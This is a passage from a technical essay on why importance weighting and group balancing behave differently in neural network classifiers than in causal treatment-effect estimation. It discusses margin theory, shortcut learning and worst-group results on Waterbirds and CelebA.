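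A second reply is that in an anti-causal task the label can be the treatment, so joint balancing does balance a covariate across treatments. This argument is sound when the label is a biopsy result, but anyone who makes it can no longer claim that the method estimates an effect of the core feature on the label.

### Covariates that come out of training

A kidney stone's size is fixed before the surgeon picks a procedure, so adjusting for size cannot remove part of the procedure's effect. But training uses the labels to shape the features that CCDB and StableNet balance, so those features are not fixed in advance.

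*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) models a network so flexible that each training image can take whatever features reduce the loss most. In this model, all images of a class end up with identical features. These features encode only the label, so no weights can balance them across classes. The model leaves out the content of the images, so features in real networks will not become completely identical within a class, but they move in that direction when a network fits its training labels perfectly.

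Researchers can reduce the problem by fixing the features before they compute any weights, as in CCDB and last-layer retraining. They could also use features from a network trained on other data, without these labels. These steps fix the order of events but do not control what the features describe. A network trained on other photographs may still represent the shape of a duck, and balancing on that shape would remove information the classifier needs.

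Joint balancing also lacks a safeguard that Rubin valued in estimating treatment effects, which is to choose the weights without looking at the outcomes. It computes its weights from the labels, which are the outcomes the classifier learns to predict.

### Weights in networks that fit all their data

The weights in the kidney stone study always affect the answer, because the adjusted success rate is a weighted average. Weights also affect a small classifier that has to get some training images wrong, because they determine which mistakes add most to the loss. A large network can classify every training image correctly, so it doesn't have to trade one mistake against another.

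Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs with 5,000 images of each. They weighted the two classes at ratios ranging from 256:1 in favour of one to 256:1 in favour of the other. The weighting had a large effect early in training, but the effect had mostly disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the class of a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The 82% is slightly inflated because each weighting was represented by the majority vote of nine networks. A penalty on large network parameters (L2 regularisation) restored some of the effect, as did batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not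 restore the effect.

The reason is visible in the loss function. Let m be the margin of an image, meaning the network's score in favour of the correct class. For large margins, cross-entropy is close to e^(−m), and a weight u changes it to

u e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln u))

A weight therefore only shifts the margin by a constant. For a waterbird on land in the joint-balancing scheme, u is 14.7 and the shift is 2.7, which is large when margins are around 3 but very small once they reach 300. If a linear classifier can separate the classes, continued training keeps increasing the margins, and the boundary approaches the maximum-margin boundary, the one furthest from the nearest points, with or without weights. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022) point out that a weight of 3 is equivalent to three copies of an example, and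 copies do not move the maximum-margin boundary.

Larger models can therefore make weighted training worse for rare groups. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of increasing width on CelebA, weighting all four groups equally. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. In networks wide enough to fit all the training images, that error rose above 60%, although average accuracy improved. On Waterbirds, with classifiers built on fixed features, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while models that fitted all the training images had errors of at least 42.4%.

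They explain this by how much each solution has to memorise. A classifier that uses the background only has to memorise the images whose background doesn't match their label, whereas one that uses a noisy core feature has to memorise every image where that feature is unclear. Training tends to find the solution that requires less memorising. Discarding images from the large groups changes how much each solution has to memorise, but weighting does not. A large network trained on 3.4% of the CelebA training data, divided equally among the groups, reached a worst-group error of 15.1%.

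In a large medical study, weighting and discarding would estimate the same effect and differ mainly in precision. The choice matters much more in neural networks. Hill and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy varied dramatically between discarding, resampling and reweighting, while average accuracy was nearly identical. Discarding is not always the best choice. When *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) balanced only the classes, worst-group accuracy on CelebA collapsed over long training with resampling and reweighting, but on Waterbirds discarding was harmful. Cutting the landbirds to the number of waterbirds reduces their number by a factor of 3.31, which leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water.

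Researchers have found several ways to restore the effect of weighting, but most of them change what the weights should be. Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the exponential tail of cross-entropy and replace it with a loss that falls off more slowly, such as 1/m, where m is the margin. The final boundary then depends on the weights. In a setting with many more dimensions than examples, each example's influence on the classifier is proportional to the cube root of its weight. If one class is ten times rarer, each of its examples needs 10³ = 1,000 times the weight of an example from the common class for the two classes to have equal influence. On a small sample of CelebA, squared weights with this loss gave the best results.

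Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study last-layer retraining, where the number of parameters is comparable to the number of examples but the data are usually not separable. If the rare class has share π and there are δ parameters per example, the best weight for its examples under a squared loss is

(1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1) · δ/(2π − δ)

The first term is the ordinary weight, and the second corrects for the size of the model. When δ exceeds 2π, no weight can equalise the errors of the two classes. For π = δ = 0.2, the ordinary weight is 4 and the best one is 7. Their formulas then give an error of 5.5% in each class with the best weight and 9.1% with discarding, if the two class averages are also 4 standard deviations apart. Weighting is therefore better than discarding in this case, whereas Sagawa and colleagues found the opposite for large networks.

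Stopping early is the simplest remedy. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a small network on four digit classes, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without weights, the network separated the two common digits by step 40 but the two rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their theoretical model, the time needed to learn a distinction depends on how common the classes are. Using the square roots of the ordinary weights makes the network learn all distinctions equally fast, but training reaches the same end point with or without weights.

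The table compares the weights these theories recommend when one class is ten times as common as the other.

| Setting | Weight on each rare example |
|---|---|
| Weighted average over a balanced population | 10 |
| Equal learning speed early in training (Zhao and Thrampoulidis) | 3.2 |
| Last layer with one parameter per ten examples (Stromberg and colleagues) | 21 |
| Network that fits all its data, loss with a slow tail (Wang and colleagues) | 1,000 |
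| Network that fits all its data, cross-entropy, trained to the end | No weight has a lasting effect |

Only the weight in the first row is an inverse probability weight. The others are training settings that depend on the loss, the size of the model and when training stops. This also helps explain why weights beyond full balance worked best in some of the experiments.

In *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022) multiply each group's margin in the loss by a factor Δ instead of using weights. The effect of a constant added to the margin would fade during training for the same reason that a weight's does, but a multiplier keeps its effect at any scale. If Δ is proportional to each group's share of the data, a group with 5% of the examples ends up with a margin 19 times as large as that of a group with 95%.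 They prove that the worst-group error then becomes very small in high dimensions, provided the core feature is at least as strong as the spurious one.

A supporter of the causal account could reasonably say that the balanced distribution is still the right target and that reaching it is an engineering problem, since statisticians also trim their weights for practical reasons. The formula P(y)/P(y | s) would then describe the target, but researchers could no longer use it to determine the training weights.

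### Shortcuts when the core feature is enough

If confounding does not explain why a network relies on the background in a perception task, something else must. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, study this reliance in tasks designed to be easy, where the core feature predicts the label perfectly, the background has only two values, and the core feature and background are independent within each class. They find two separate causes, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

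Geometric skew arises because a linear classifier needs larger weights to fit more images. A classifier that ignores the background has to fit all of them with the core feature. One that uses the background gets most images right at little cost and needs the core feature only for the exceptions. The maximum-margin classifier is the one with the smallest weights that still gives every image a margin of at least 1, so it prefers the shortcut. Let r be the size of the weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all images. If the background is coded as −1 or 1, its weight w_S satisfies

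1 − 2√r ≤ w_S ≤ 1/r − 1

For r = 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the background then lowers the margin by at least 1.2, which is enough for the classifier to misclassify an image whose margin was 1. As r approaches 1, the upper limit on the weight falls to zero, so the classifier ignores the background.

Statistical skew comes from the early steps of training. If the background matches the label with probability p, the first updates change its weight in proportion to 2p − 1. Later updates can undo this, but the influence shrinks only as 1/ln t after t steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million halves it. To isolate this cause, the researchers built a dataset with equal numbers of matching and conflicting images, then repeated the matching ones until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The networks relied more on the spurious feature, even though adding copies does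 not change the geometry of the data.

Puli and colleagues show that the problem can occur even when a model has fewer parameters than training examples. They trained a linear classifier with 300 parameters on 1,000 examples. One input equalled the label. Another was a shortcut that matched the label 90% of the time but was ten times as large, so the classifier could use it with a tenth of the weight. The remaining inputs were noise. The classifier got every training example right, but its accuracy was below 40% on data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. It had used the shortcut to classify most training examples and the noise to memorise the exceptions.

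Nagarajan and colleagues showed that a classifier can fail even when the altered feature has no association with the label. They drew a line in one colour channel of every picture, whatever its class, and made the line brighter in the test pictures. A network's accuracy fell by at least 27%. Balancing the line across classes cannot help, because it is already in every picture.

Defenders have a strong reply for the remaining cases, which is that balanced data prevent the shortcut whatever its cause. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a precise condition in a simple model. If a share α of the examples follows the usual association, the network learns the spurious feature faster than the core feature exactly when

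β_S (2α − 1) > β_C

where β_S and β_C are the strengths of the two features. With 95% of the examples following the association, a spurious feature only has to be 1.11 times as strong as the core feature. With 66%, it has to be 3.1 times as strong, and with 50% no strength is enough. In the simulations of Sagawa and colleagues, too, larger models no longer hurt the worst group when all groups were the same size.

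So balancing can work even when there is no confounding to remove. But the reply justifies training on balanced data, and weighting provides only part of the benefit. Giving an image more weight is like repeating it, so weighting can offset statistical skew but leaves geometric skew unchanged. Removing geometric skew requires discarding images from common groups or collecting new ones from rare groups. The causal account does not separate weighting from these methods, because they all produce the same balanced distribution.

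If the training procedure causes the problem, researchers can also change it directly. A classifier that uses only a perfect core feature can have the same margin on every example, while one that uses a shortcut has larger margins where the shortcut helps. Puli and colleagues therefore use losses that discourage large margins. The simplest, an existing method called spectral decoupling, adds a penalty proportional to the square of the network's output. It doesn't require a causal graph, example weights or a record of S during training. The table gives its results for two ways of choosing the settings.

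| Worst-group accuracy (%) | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, chosen by worst group | 72.8 | 70.8 |
| Spectral decoupling, chosen by worst group | 81.4 | 80.5 |
| ERM, chosen by class labels alone | 57.5 | 69.1 |
| Spectral decoupling, chosen by class labels alone | 70.3 | 78.7 |

The gains are clear, though each figure is an average of only two runs. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues got even better results by discarding images until the groups were the same size, so balancing still has an advantage when S is recorded. Puli and colleagues also suggest why ERM's results vary so much between studies. On CelebA, changing the learning rate and the penalty on large weights changed its worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points, and the settings that kept the margins from growing worked best.

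### Checking the result

A classifier's predictions are easier to check than estimates of treatment effects. Nobody can directly check an estimate of an individual treatment effect, because only one of the two potential outcomes occurs. A randomised trial can check the average effect, but it may be expensive or unethical. With a classifier, the researcher can compare predictions with known labels and arrange the test set so that the spurious attribute doesn't help predict the label.

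Wang and colleagues cut the CelebA test set to 180 images per group. With an accuracy of 80% in the worst group, the standard error is 3 percentage points. That is small enough to detect the large differences between ordinary and balanced training, but too large to detect the differences of one or two points that separate many newer methods.

Such tests make the causal derivation less important. A method based on the wrong graph, or even one whose weights reverse the association, can still prove useful on a balanced test set. A treatment-effect estimate based on the wrong graph has no comparable check without a trial. The tests require a record of S for the test images and cover only recorded attributes, so a network that passes a test with balanced backgrounds may still rely on the lighting.
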